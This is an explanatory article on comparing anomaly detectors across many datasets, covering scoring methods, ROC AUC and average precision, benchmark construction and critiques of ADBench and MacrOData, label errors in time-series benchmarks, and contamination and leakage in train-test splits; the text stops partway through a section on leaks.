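# Comparing anomaly detectors across many datasets, and what such comparisons can and cannot show

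## What is being compared: detectors, scores and the results table

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the few items in a collection that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment, an intrusion in a log of network traffic, a broken sensor or a cancerous cell in a tissue sample. Most methods take a table of data with one row per item and one column per feature (a measured property such as an amount or a temperature). They then give each item an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more unusual items. Such a method is called an anomaly detector or outlier detector.

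Researchers usually look for the best anomaly detector by comparing many detectors on many datasets with known anomalies. Developers of safety classifiers, which label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, make similar comparisons. How far anyone can trust the results depends on what went into the comparison, starting with the definition of "anomaly".

### Anomalies and outliers

An anomaly is an item that comes from a different process than the rest, such as a card payment made by a thief instead of the cardholder. An outlier is an item that lies far from the others, whatever produced it. The two often coincide, but when a cardholder buys an engagement ring, the payment is an outlier and not an anomaly. A thief's payments can also be anomalies without being outliers, if he spends small sums at the victim's usual supermarket.

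A detector without labels can measure only how far an item lies from the others, which may be a reason to suspect an anomaly but can't confirm one. People who use such a detector hope that outliers will turn out to be anomalies. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) call this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption and report that it predominates in the literature. They think the statistician D. M. Hawkins expressed it well in 1980, when he defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism".

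The alternative is to model the anomalies as well as the normal items, which takes either a good understanding of the anomalies or plenty of labelled examples. Users seldom have either, because attackers on computer networks change their methods, machines fail in new ways, and cancer is a family of diseases.

The assumption fails in several ways. Adversaries try to blend in with normal behaviour. A single process may also produce so many similar anomalies that they form a dense cluster and no longer look rare, an effect called "masking". Irrelevant columns also cause errors, because each one has its own extreme values, and a normal item may have one of them. As Emmott and colleagues point out, a user without labels can specify what counts as an anomaly only by choosing the columns.

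For the same reason, a test dataset should combine items from two processes. If a researcher relabels the extreme values of one distribution as anomalies, the assumption holds by construction and the test cannot detect its failure. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) has separate collections for semantic anomalies, such as frauds and faults labelled in the original data, and for statistical outliers, made by treating the minority classes of ordinary classification data as anomalous.

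### How the standard detectors score an item

*k-nearest neighbours (kNN)* scores an item by its distance to the nearest items in the training data. One version uses the distance to the k-th nearest item, and another uses the average distance to the k nearest. The two can rank items differently, so studies that report kNN results should specify the version used.

*Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* compares an item's average distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' average distances to their own neighbours. Suppose that one item lies 2 units from a tight group whose members sit 0.1 apart, and that the members of a loose group elsewhere sit 3 apart. The ordinary members of the loose group look more unusual than the lone item by plain distance (3 against 2), but the LOF ratio is roughly 20 for the lone item and 1 for the loose group's members. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced the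 method in *LOF* in 2000. They also argued for treating outlierness as a matter of degree, whereas earlier work had treated it as a yes-or-no property.

*Isolation Forest* builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random cut-off within the range of a randomly chosen column, until items are isolated. Isolating an outlier tends to take few splits, so an item with a short average path through the trees gets a high score.

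*The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM)* uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two items, to place the data implicitly in a space with many dimensions. It then fits a boundary in that space that separates all but a small fraction of the data from the origin. An item's score is its signed distance from the boundary, positive on the same side as the origin.

*Gaussian mixtures* describe the data as a sum of several bell-shaped distributions. An item gets a high score where the fitted density is low, and the score is usually the negative logarithm of that density. A single mixture can be unreliable, so Emmott and colleagues fitted 15 mixtures for each number of components from one to six, discarded the numbers of components that described the data badly, and averaged the rest.

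Each of these methods assumes a particular definition of unusual. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed how much this matters in *ADBench*, a benchmark of 30 algorithms, using synthetic data. They fitted a statistical model to the normal items of a real dataset, discarded its original anomalies, and generated new normal items together with anomalies of a known type. LOF did best on local anomalies, which deviate only from their immediate neighbourhood, and kNN did best on global ones, which lie far from everything. A ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on which types of anomaly the datasets contain.

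Pretrained tabular models can score a new dataset without being fitted or tuned to it. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called OutFormer once, on many synthetic datasets with labelled anomalies. For a new dataset, the user supplies the unlabelled training rows as context, together with the items to score, and the network returns its predictions in a single pass with its weights unchanged. Its assumptions about the data come from the generator of the synthetic datasets. When the same researchers trained an earlier model of this kind on one family of synthetic anomalies, its average ROC AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.994 on that family but 0.748 on data from Gaussian mixtures.

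Other researchers start from TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction on tables. One adaptation predicts each column in turn and averages the errors to get an anomaly score. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) instead applies kNN to the network's internal representation of each item.

### Training data and settings

In clean training, the user fits the detector only on items known to be normal. In contaminated training, the training data are unlabelled and contain some anomalies. Training data for fraud detection are usually contaminated, because investigators check only a small fraction of transactions and the rest are recorded as normal. Contamination harms detection because an anomaly in the training data makes similar anomalies in the test data look normal. A kNN detector, for example, gives such a test anomaly a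 low score because it has a close neighbour in the training data.

Bershtman and Cohen tested both clean and contaminated training on the same 47 datasets. For clean training, they fitted the detectors on 70% of the normal items and tested them on the remaining normal items plus every anomaly. For contaminated training, they split all items 70/30 and kept the anomaly share (the fraction of items that are anomalies) the same in both parts. Emmott and colleagues also used contaminated training, but without splitting the data, so their detectors scored the same unlabelled items they were fitted on.

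In real datasets, supposedly "clean" training data can contain outlier-like rows, which Zhou and Akoglu (2026) call "hidden pollution" in *When Less Compute Is More*. Contamination can also change how detectors rank. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), LOF and kNN were among the five best detectors on clean data, but at 1% contamination they lost more than half of their F1 score, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms. Isolation Forest's score barely changed.

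Most detectors also have hyperparameters, settings that the user fixes before fitting, such as the number of neighbours k. Without labelled anomalies, there is little to guide the choice. Emmott and colleagues set LOF's k to 3% of the dataset because that was the smallest value at which the software ran reliably on all their data. For Isolation Forest, they drew samples of 2,048 items instead of the 256 its inventors suggest, because they had found that the larger size worked best, which a user without labels could hardly have discovered. Their one-class SVM did poorly, but they concluded only that it is hard to set up well, not that it is a poor algorithm. The results in a column headed "LOF" or "one-class SVM" therefore apply to one implementation with one policy for choosing its settings.

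### From scores to a performance value

To act on scores, a user needs a threshold. *FoMo X* (2026), a paper on explaining the output of pretrained detectors, gives the standard rule of declaring an item an outlier if its score exceeds a chosen value. Choosing that value without labels is as awkward as choosing k, and most comparisons postpone the problem by measuring only how well a detector orders the items. Using the order also avoids the need for a common scale, which raw scores lack because one detector returns distances and another logarithms of densities.

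The two most common measures are ROC AUC and average precision (AP). ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item, with ties counting half. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal items wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. AP is the mean of the precision at each anomaly when items are ranked from highest score to lowest. The precision at an anomaly is the fraction of items from the top of the ranking through that anomaly that are anomalies.

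Take ten items, two of them anomalies, and a detector that ranks the anomalies first and fourth.

| Rank by score | Item | Precision at this anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anomaly | 1/1 |
| 2 | normal | |
| 3 | normal | |
| 4 | anomaly | 2/4 |
| 5 to 10 | normal (six items) | |

For ROC AUC, two anomalies and eight normal items make 16 pairs. The first anomaly outscores all eight normal items and the second outscores six of them, so the value is 14/16 = 0.875. AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Flagging the top three items would catch one anomaly and raise two false alarms, while flagging the top four would catch both anomalies with the same two false alarms. Both measures summarise the whole ordering and don't account for where the user will cut it.

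A random ordering has an expected ROC AUC of 0.5. For AP, the textbook baseline is the share of anomalies, here 0.2, but Emmott and colleagues warn that this approximation can be bad when anomalies are few. For the ten items here, averaging AP over all 45 possible placements of the two anomalies gives about 0.37. An AP of 0.75 is therefore about twice the chance level, rather than nearly four times, as the textbook baseline would suggest. The choice between ROC AUC and AP also matters because they can favour different detectors.

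### The results table

Repeating this for every detector on every dataset produces the results table, which has one row per dataset, one column per detector and a performance value in each cell. Almost everything a comparison reports, such as means, ranks and significance tests, comes from this table. Studies differ considerably in how they fill it.

| Study | Rows (datasets) | Columns (detectors) | What a cell holds |
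|---|---|---|---|
| Emmott and colleagues | 25,685, built from 19 sources | 8 | one result |
| Han and colleagues | 57 | 14 without labels, 16 with | mean of three repeats |
| Ding and colleagues, MacrOData | 2,446 | 14 | one split; for classical and deep detectors, a mean over several settings |
| Bershtman and Cohen | 47 | 18 | mean of five random splits |

The numbers in such a grid would come out differently if the researchers did the work again, for three separate reasons.

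One is the particular items in a dataset. If the second anomaly in the example had ranked third instead of fourth, ROC AUC would have risen from 0.875 to 0.94 and AP from 0.75 to 0.83. Real datasets are larger, but some still contain few anomalies. The Wine dataset in ADBench has only ten, so each accounts for a tenth of the ROC AUC, and Ding and colleagues consider the dataset statistically unreliable for that reason.

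Another source of variation is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines which items go into training and which cuts an Isolation Forest makes. (kNN uses no randomness itself, so its result is fixed once the split is fixed.) Averaging over seeds easily reduces this variation. It reduces the variation from items less, because every split draws on the same items, and a dataset with ten anomalies still has only ten after a hundred seeds.

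Results also depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Emmott and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a transformed ROC AUC from the detector, the source dataset and four properties of each test set, such as its share of anomalies. The full regression explained 50% of the variation in results. It explained 45% without the detector and 26% without the source dataset.

That contrast somewhat overstates the problem for a comparison. Much of a source's effect on scores comes from its difficulty, which is common to every detector in the row and cancels when they are compared. The tendency of particular detectors to suit particular datasets does not cancel. To show how much this tendency can change a ranking, the same researchers deliberately picked four of their 19 sources. Isolation Forest, which ranked first on both measures over the whole collection, dropped to third on both. A kernel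 density estimator now led on ROC AUC, and LODA, which averages histograms over random projections of the data, led on AP. An author could therefore have presented either one as the best detector by reporting a single measure.

Most readers of a comparison want to know how the detectors would do on a new dataset of some stated kind, which they already have or expect to have. For them, the datasets in the table are a sample of that kind. Using more seeds and more items per dataset makes the existing results more precise, but estimating how much results may differ on the next dataset requires more datasets, suitably chosen.

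A comparison has to state what kind of dataset it covers, because every study restricts this. Emmott and colleagues took numeric tables of at least 1,000 rows and at most 200 features from one public repository, and excluded time series. A bank with a mostly unverified payment history and one fraud in several thousand transactions needs to know how detectors perform when the training data is contaminated and anomalies are very rare. Results from clean training on datasets with 10% anomalies don't measure that.

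## Choosing and building the datasets

Datasets for testing anomaly detectors are of three kinds. Some contain real anomalies that people have labeled, such as confirmed frauds. Others are classification datasets in which a researcher treats one or more of the classes as anomalous. The rest are synthetic.

### What each source can show

A test on a bank's confirmed frauds measures how well a detector finds the frauds that the bank's investigators find. This is close to what the bank wants to know, but any fraud the investigators missed is labelled normal, so a detector that flags it is penalized for a false alarm. Emmott and colleagues consider such data very useful for refining a detector for one application. Privacy or security concerns often prevent the owners from publishing the data, so other researchers can't repeat the test or add it to a larger comparison.

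Classification datasets are plentiful and keep the irregularities of real measurements. Their classes also come from different processes, which a test of anomaly detection needs. But nobody collected the minority class because it was anomalous. If a researcher treats one group of letters in a handwriting dataset as normal and another as anomalous, a detector that does not flag the second group has not made a mistake in any ordinary sense. Such data show whether a detector can separate two real populations after a researcher has made one of them rare.

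With synthetic data, the researcher knows why each anomaly is anomalous. Han and colleagues made local anomalies by multiplying the covariance of a fitted Gaussian mixture by five, and global ones by drawing each column uniformly from a range slightly wider than its real one. For "dependency" anomalies they removed the relations between columns, and for clustered ones they moved the centre of the data to five times its original value. If a detector fails on one of these types, the researcher can identify the kind of deviation it missed. However, whoever writes the generator also decides which detector's assumptions will hold.

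Synthetic data may also be too easy. Emmott and colleagues built a synthetic source as a control, with normal items drawn from a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution and anomalies spread evenly over a surrounding cube. Among the datasets on which at least one detector beat chance, the best detector did worse on those from real sources than on the synthetic ones. The difference was not significant for one real source, yeast, because hardly any of its datasets met that condition. They recommend against synthetic data in general, though they acknowledge that another generator might have produced harder problems.

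### How Emmott and colleagues built 25,685 datasets

Emmott and colleagues wanted to use real data while keeping the control that synthetic data allow. They began with 19 source datasets from the public UCI repository. Four had two classes, ten had more than two, and five were regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number such as the quality of a wine.

They then divided each source into candidate normal items and candidate anomalies. If a source had two classes, the smaller one supplied the anomalies. If it had more, they trained a random forest (a supervised classifier that combines many decision trees) and recorded which classes it confused. They linked the classes into a tree along the strongest confusions and put neighbours in opposite groups, which separated the classes that were hardest to tell apart. They split regression data at the median of the number to be predicted.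 This method is the least convincing, since an item just above the median and one just below it hardly come from different processes.

From these candidates they drew datasets with chosen values of four properties.

- Difficulty is how easily an item could be mistaken for one of the other group. They trained a classifier on the labels, took the probability it gave to the wrong group for each item, and averaged over the dataset. In the hardest band the average was above 0.5, so even a model that had seen the labels was mostly wrong.
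- The anomaly share was 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10%.
- Clustering is the logarithm of the variance of the normal items divided by the variance of the anomalies. A positive value means that the anomalies are packed more tightly than the normal items, and a negative one that they are more scattered.
- Irrelevant features are extra columns. To make one, they picked a real column and filled the new one with values drawn from it at random, so that it had a realistic distribution but no information about the labels.

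They measured irrelevance by how much the extra columns increased the average distance between items, aiming for 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times the original. Distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of columns, so doubling the distance takes four times as many columns. A dataset with ten real columns therefore needs thirty columns of noise to reach the highest target.

Each property also had a control setting, at which it was left unchanged. That makes 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 360 combinations of settings. The target was five datasets per combination from each of 19 sources, or 34,200 in total, but some sources ran out of suitable items, and the final number was 25,685. No dataset had more than 6,000 items. Because the datasets all reuse items from the same 19 sources, they amount to far fewer than 25,685 independent tests.

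### Checking datasets against a random ranking

If every detector does no better than chance on a dataset, the dataset can't show which detector is best. To find such datasets, Emmott and colleagues shuffled the items a million times for each combination of anomaly count and normal-item count, and computed ROC AUC and AP for each shuffle. A detector passed at a significance level of 0.001 if its result was better than 99.9% of the shuffles. They called it a benchmark failure when all eight detectors failed.

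At the 0.001 level, 41% of the datasets failed by ROC AUC and 51% by AP. At the more usual 0.05 level, 24% failed by ROC AUC and 28% by AP. The stricter level is better here because a dataset without any signal has eight chances to pass by luck, one per detector. The probability of at least one lucky pass could be as high as 40% at the 0.05 level, but is at most 0.8% at the 0.001 level.

The failure rate depended heavily on the anomaly share. The second and third columns of the table are calculated for a dataset of the maximum size, 6,000 items.

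| Anomaly share | Anomalies in 6,000 items | ROC AUC needed to pass | Failed by ROC AUC | Failed by AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.84 | 73% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.66 | 54% | 69% |
| 1% | 60 | 0.62 | 44% | 58% |
| 5% | 300 | 0.55 | 24% | 31% |
| 10% | 600 | 0.54 | 25% | 30% |

The third column explains much of the trend. In a random ranking, each anomaly is equally likely to land anywhere, and ROC AUC is close to the anomalies' average position on a scale from 0 to 1. That average varies more when there are fewer anomalies. If normal items far outnumber anomalies, a detector needs a ROC AUC of roughly 0.5 + 0.9/√a to pass, where a is the number of anomalies. A detector that reaches 0.80 fails on a dataset with six anomalies but passes easily on one with sixty. For this reason, Emmott and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates at different anomaly shares as differences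 in quality.

The same effect distorts the results on the datasets that remain after the failures are discarded. Among these, datasets with very few anomalies looked comparatively easy, which the researchers attributed to higher variance, with more very high and very low scores. The filter adds to the distortion because a dataset with six anomalies can pass it only if some detector reaches 0.84, and part of that score is often luck.

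The failure rate hardly changes as the share of anomalies rises from 5% to 10%, so a shortage of anomalies can't explain why a quarter of datasets still fail. One cause is difficulty, since 75% of datasets in the hardest band failed by ROC AUC, against 28% in the easiest. Irrelevant columns raised the failure rate from 31% to 52%.

Failure rates also varied widely by source. Datasets made from the yeast data, which describe proteins, failed 97% of the time by ROC AUC and 98% by AP. By ROC AUC, the rate was 68% for data on the release years of songs and 63% for letter recognition, but only 9% for Shuttle and 5% for Page Blocks. Emmott and colleagues advise against using the yeast, song and letter data again. They also suggest starting from two-class data, which failed 25% of the time, compared with 45% for data with more classes and 52% for regression data. The second suggestion is harder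 to accept, because they deliberately split the many-class data in a confusing way, and a less confusing split might have closed some of the gap.

Whether a dataset fails as a benchmark depends on the detectors tried. A new method might find anomalies that all eight missed, and a collection without the failed datasets would hide its advantage. Failed datasets with many anomalies are therefore worth keeping aside, but those with only six anomalies are of little use.

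Datasets can also be too easy. Emmott and colleagues ran a trivial detector that scores each item by its distance from the mean of the data. Isolation Forest's ROC AUC was typically about 11% higher than the trivial detector's and LOF's about 7% higher, while the one-class SVM's was about 10% lower. They also describe a published detector that sometimes did well even when its setting made it do little more than approximate the distance from the mean. A ROC AUC of 0.95 is hard to interpret without the trivial detector's result for comparison.

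### ADBench and its critics

Most recent papers on tabular anomaly detection test on ADBench. Han and colleagues assembled its 57 datasets by combining 47 existing ones, some from Emmott and colleagues' sources, with ten new ones they made from images and text. They kept only datasets with an anomaly share below 40%, and the median share is 5%.

Ding and colleagues have criticised the collection at length. They have a stake in this criticism because they offer a replacement, but readers can check several of their points against the list of datasets in *Supplementary Material for ADBench*.

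They object to near-duplicate datasets, which give one kind of data extra weight. Two of their three examples look right. Cardio and Cardiotocography each have 21 columns, with 1,831 and 2,114 items, and satellite and satimage-2 each have 36 columns, with 6,435 and 5,803 items. The third pair looks like a mistake, since breastw has 683 items and nine columns, while mammography has 11,183 items and six columns. They also missed landsat and satellite, which have the same number of items and columns but different items marked as anomalous. They complain that the thyroid data have only five columns, but the list gives six.

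The wine dataset is not the only one in ADBench with very few anomalies. Lymphography has six, glass nine, WBC and WDBC ten each, and Hepatitis thirteen. Large datasets can have the same problem. The smtp data contain 30 anomalies among 95,156 items, and Han and colleagues cut every dataset of more than 10,000 items down to 10,000. A proportional sample would keep about three of the 30, of which about one would fall into the 30% they used for testing. (They also resampled datasets with fewer than 1,000 items up to 1,000, which adds copies and no new anomalies.)

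Other datasets barely distinguish between detectors. Ding and colleagues report that most detectors score above 0.90 ROC AUC on breastw, thyroid and fraud, and below 0.60 on yeast, vertebral, speech and Imdb. Detectors therefore did badly on yeast in two collections whose makers prepared it separately. A small difference between two detectors on such a dataset can be noise, yet it affects their mean ranks as much as a large difference on another dataset.

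The ten new datasets are embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an image or a text. Han and colleagues used ResNet18 for images, which gives 512 columns, and BERT for text, which gives 768. They argue that many older detectors cannot run on raw images, and that users may want to know how such detectors do on embeddings. That is reasonable, but embeddings are a poor stand-in for ordinary tables. Of the eleven datasets in ADBench with more than 500 columns, ten are embeddings, so a finding about "high-dimensional data" in ADBench is mostly about the output of two networks. Some of the labels are also odd. In the Amazon and Imdb data, the anomalies are negative reviews, but being negative does not make a review an outlier among reviews.

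Ding and colleagues object that ADBench contains mostly global outliers. They came to this view by asking why three seemingly unrelated detectors did similarly well on it. The first was plain kNN. The second, DTE-NP, comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, but Ding and colleagues showed that it ranks items exactly as the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours does. The third, FoMo-0D, was a pretrained network whose synthetic training anomalies came from Gaussian distributions with inflated variance. All three suit anomalies that look like normal items with a lot of Gaussian noise added, so ADBench's anomalies probably look like that.

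The inference is plausible but loose, because it is based on which detectors succeed rather than on inspecting the anomalies. In Han and colleagues' synthetic tests, kNN reached an average AP of 0.66 on local anomalies, second only to LOF's 0.71, and its 0.58 on dependency anomalies matched the best. It did badly only on clustered anomalies, with 0.49 against 0.94 for the best detector. Its success on ADBench is therefore evidence that the collection is not full of clustered anomalies, but it hardly helps distinguish global anomalies from local ones. The word "global" also fits FoMo-0D's training anomalies poorly, because they deviated only in a random subset of columns.

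### MacrOData's filters

Ding and colleagues' replacement, MacrOData, has three parts: OddBench (790 datasets), OvRBench (856) and SynBench (800). The first two draw on TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web. That is too many to inspect by hand, so the quality of these two parts depends on automatic filters.

For both parts, they first removed columns with more than 25% missing values, rows with any missing value, and columns that looked like row numbers. They then dropped tables that had fewer than 1,000 rows, fewer than three numeric columns, or no text category that could serve as a label. This left about 11 million tables, which they split evenly between the two parts.

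For OddBench, they then looked for tables in which exactly one value of a category column contained a word from a list, such as "fraud", "defect" or "failure". They labeled the rows with that value as anomalies. They removed duplicates and kept only tables on which a supervised random forest reached a ROC AUC of at least 0.60. That left 2,907 candidates, which they inspected by hand. They judged 1,300 of these to be about anomaly detection, and removing further duplicates left 790.

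More than half of the tables that the keywords had picked out were irrelevant. Of the relevant ones, 510, or 39%, were duplicates that the automatic check had missed. That check computes a kind of fingerprint for every column and drops one of two tables that share any fingerprint. It catches copies with reordered or deleted columns, but it misses a copy that lacks a few rows, because every column's fingerprint changes. It would also miss versions of one table from different dates, which only the manual inspection could catch.

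The keyword rule assumes that the word names the outcome of a different process. This is usually true of "fraud", but the assumption is less reliable for other words on the list, such as "fail", "critical", "extreme", "rare" and "variance". A student who fails an exam may just have a score below the pass mark, and a "critical" stock level may be a low value of a number in the next column. Such labels mark the tail of one distribution, which a test dataset should avoid. If the number is still in the table, the label can also be worked out directly from the detector's input. The rule further assumes that the other rows are normal, when they may only be rows that nobody examined. Manual inspection can establish that a table is about faults, but not that someone recorded them correctly.

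The forest requirement mainly excludes tables whose columns carry no usable information about the label, which makes sense because no detector could do well on them except by luck. But the forest learns from labelled anomalies and does best when new anomalies resemble old ones. If a table has a few dozen anomalies, each unusual in its own way, a forest may learn nothing that helps it detect new ones, while a simple distance measure finds them all. Han and colleagues observed a milder version of this, in which detectors that used labels generally did worse than the best unsupervised one on local, global and dependency anomalies, and matched it only on clustered ones. A forest can do worse than an unsupervised detector and still reach 0.60, so the requirement probably excludes few useful tables where anomalies are plentiful. But the useful tables it does exclude contain the kind of problem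 for which people most need unsupervised detection.

The threshold can also admit tables with no signal. If such a table has only ten anomalies to test on, a forest will reach 0.60 by chance about one time in seven. Ding and colleagues also list no filter against tables that are too easy, such as those where a single column reveals the label.

Selecting tables by the forest's success also affects one of their conclusions. They report that a supervised forest consistently beats OutFormer, their best unsupervised detector, on both OddBench and OvRBench, and they treat the gap as a measure of how much unsupervised methods could improve. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because they had removed the tables on which the forest did badly.

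OvRBench consists of classification datasets converted for anomaly detection. From TabLib, Ding and colleagues took tables with a column named "label" or "target" that had two to ten values, one of them covering at least half of the rows. They treated this majority class as normal and the other classes as anomalies, then discarded anomalies until their share reached a value drawn at random between 5% and 20%. Another 201 datasets came from established classification collections. Ding and colleagues describe the anomalies as statistical outliers, but none of their filters tests whether these items lie far from the rest. The forest filter tests only whether the anomalies can be separated from normal items using labels. Because the researchers chose the anomaly shares, OvRBench also doesn't show how detectors perform when one item in a thousand is an anomaly.

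SynBench has 160 datasets for each of five types of anomaly. One type comes from Gaussian mixtures with inflated variance in some columns. Two come from simulated chains of cause and effect, in which the anomaly is either a shock to one variable or a broken or reversed link. The last two come from copulas, which let the researcher set each column's distribution separately from the relations between columns. These anomalies either have extreme values or violate those relations. SynBench is more varied than most synthetic tests, but its Gaussian mixture datasets are generated the same way as FoMo-0D's training data, so FoMo-0D's results on them measure how well it learned its training task.

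### Wrong labels and trivial problems in time series

In a time series, such as a sensor's readings, the label marks a moment or stretch of time. Time series researchers argued publicly about their test data earlier than those who work on tabular data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others, and claimed that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws. They concluded that much of the apparent progress of recent years might be an illusion.

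One of the flaws is triviality. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) summarises the argument that many of the anomalies are so obvious that a single line of code finds them. If a sensor normally reads between 0 and 1 and the anomaly is a reading of 50, finding it is no evidence that a neural network is a good detector. Wu and Keogh also noticed that many anomalies come near the end of a series, perhaps because recording stopped when the machine broke. A detector that simply gives later moments higher scores would do well on such data.

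They also reported that all of the benchmarks had normal stretches marked as anomalous and real anomalies left unmarked. These two kinds of error affect scores differently. If 10% of the marked anomalies were really normal, a perfect detector would have a ROC AUC of about 0.95, and any detector that scored higher would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes or getting lucky. If instead the labellers had found only half of the anomalies, and the marked half made up 1% of the data, a perfect detector's ROC AUC would still be about 0.995. Its AP, however, would drop to about 0.5, because half of the items at the top of its list would count as false alarms.

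Wu and Keogh published their own collection, the UCR archive, as a remedy. Its anomalies are realistic but synthetic, and each series contains only one variable, so it can't test detectors that depend on relations between several sensors. Liu and Paparrizos's *The Elephant in the Room* later introduced TSB-AD, a curated set of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Park and Kang's *PAANO* (2026) credits TSB-AD with correcting inconsistent labels and dropping unrealistic restrictions, such as anomalies occurring only once or only at the end. The paper adds that under stricter evaluation, large neural networks showed no significant advantage over simpler methods. The stricter evaluation changed the performance measures as well as the data, so it is unclear how much of the earlier advantage came from bad datasets.

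### A checklist for admitting a dataset

The following checks take little time compared with running the detectors. Whoever runs the comparison should set the rules for rejecting datasets before seeing any results, and publish the list of rejected datasets with the reasons.

1. Name the process behind the normal items and the one behind the anomalies. If the anomalies are only the high or low values of a single measurement, reject the dataset.
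2. Find out who assigned the labels, and whether anyone examined the items labelled normal. Look at a sample of the anomalies, and at the normal items that several detectors score highest.
3. Count the distinct anomalies that will be in the test part, leaving out copies. Compute 0.5 + 0.9/√a for that number. If good detectors could plausibly score below this value, the dataset can't distinguish them from chance.
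4. Run the distance from the mean, and each column alone, as detectors. For time series, add the position in the series. If one of these solves the problem, leave the dataset out or report it separately.
5. Train a supervised model on the labels. If its result is nearly perfect, search for a column that encodes the label. If it is near chance, check whether the anomalies are few or very diverse before rejecting the dataset.
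6. Compare the dataset with those already admitted, by origin, number of columns and the values in individual columns. Treat versions of the same source as one source.
7. Record whether the anomalies are real, recast from a class, or synthetic, whether the columns are measurements or embeddings, and whether the anomaly share is natural or chosen. Report results for these groups separately.
8. Ask whether the intended reader could meet a dataset like this one. A hospital that monitors patients learns little from a detector's success on handwritten letters, however clean the labels are.

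## Splitting the data, setting hyperparameters and preventing leaks

Once the datasets are ready, the researcher has to decide which items each detector learns from, which settings it uses, and whether anyone may look at the test labels before the results are final. These decisions can change how the detectors rank, yet papers often cover them in a sentence or two.

### Clean and contaminated training give different rankings

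Bershtman and Cohen ran both kinds of training on the same 47 ADBench datasets. The table gives the mean ROC AUC of five detectors and their mean rank among 18 methods.

| Detector | Clean: ROC AUC | Clean: rank | Contaminated: ROC AUC | Contaminated: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.851 | 4.4 | 0.739 | 7.8 |
| LOF | 0.829 | 6.2 | 0.654 | 11.8 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.796 | 8.4 | 0.764 | 7.2 |
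| COPOD | 0.745 | 11.3 | 0.744 | 8.4 |
| SOD | 0.587 | 15.6 | 0.691 | 11.7 |

kNN is the best existing detector in the comparison when the training data is clean, but Isolation Forest is the best when it is contaminated. LOF, trained on contaminated data, has the lowest mean ROC AUC of all 18 methods. COPOD, which scores an item by how extreme its values are in each column, performs almost the same either way.

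An anomaly in the training data can make a detector miss similar anomalies in the test data, but one is rarely enough. The kNN detector in this comparison averages the distances to an item's 20 nearest neighbours, so a test anomaly's score drops sharply only if most of those neighbours are anomalies too. That can happen when anomalies form a tight cluster. On http, a network traffic dataset, kNN's ROC AUC was 0.999 when the training data was free of anomalies and 0.016 when it contained them. The second figure means that nearly every anomaly scored lower than nearly every normal item. Bershtman and Cohen had cut this dataset to 10,000 items, which left about 39 anomalies, about 27 of them in the training data. All 20 of a test anomaly's nearest neighbours could therefore be training anomalies.

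LOF also struggles with clustered anomalies, because an anomaly surrounded by other anomalies gets a ratio near 1 however far the cluster lies from the normal data. On http, LOF dropped from 0.999 to 0.268. Isolation Forest builds each tree from a small sample, usually of 256 items, and on http such a sample contains about one anomaly, which a few splits can isolate. Isolation Forest reached 1.000 on http with contaminated training data.

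The http dataset also accounts for most of Isolation Forest's lead over kNN under contamination. Without it, the lead in mean ROC AUC shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.4 (a point is 0.01). Across all 47 datasets, Isolation Forest does better on 25 and kNN on 21, with one tie. Contamination clearly removes kNN's advantage, but these results hardly show that Isolation Forest is the better detector.

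The two kinds of training also used different test sets. In clean training, the number of normal items used equals 70% of the whole dataset, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text describes it as 70% of the normal items. If 100 of 1,000 items are anomalies, the detector trains on 700 normal items and then scores the other 200 normal items and all 100 anomalies. Anomalies make up a third of that test set, compared with a tenth with contaminated training. AP depends on this share, so kNN's drop in mean AP from 0.762 to 0.353 is not due to contamination alone. On SpamBase, where 40% of items are anomalies, the clean test set has only four normal items.

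The difference in test sets probably explains the odd result for SOD, a neighbour-based detector that did better with contaminated training. SOD is one of four detectors in the comparison that compute part of their statistics from the batch of items they are scoring. With clean training, that batch contains a high proportion of anomalies. COF, another of the four, also did better with contaminated training, scoring 0.664 compared with 0.557 for clean training.

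Isolating the effect of contamination requires holding the test set fixed. Bershtman and Cohen did this on eight datasets with many anomalies. They set aside half of the test anomalies, added increasing numbers of them to clean training data, and scored the same test items each time. They tested Isolation Forest and ZEN, their TabPFN-based version of kNN, which gives less weight to training items that lie far from their own neighbours. This weighting improved ZEN by 0.1 points when 2% of the training data were anomalies and by 2.0 points at 20%. The trend fits the explanation above, although even the gain at 20% was not significant on eight datasets (p = 0.08). They did not repeat the experiment with plain kNN or LOF, which had lost the most.

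A benchmark that trains detectors only on normal items can't settle which detector to use for unsupervised detection, and vice versa. Every dataset in MacrOData has a fixed clean split, with half of the normal items for training and everything else for testing. Ding and colleagues note that users can merge the two parts for unsupervised detection, but then the detector scores the same items it was fitted on.

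### Copies of an item in both training and test data

A leak occurs when information from the test data reaches the detector, or the person configuring it, before the test. Bershtman and Cohen found one in ADBench's official code. The code enlarges small datasets to 1,000 items by sampling with replacement before it splits them, so copies of one item can end up in both the training and test sets.

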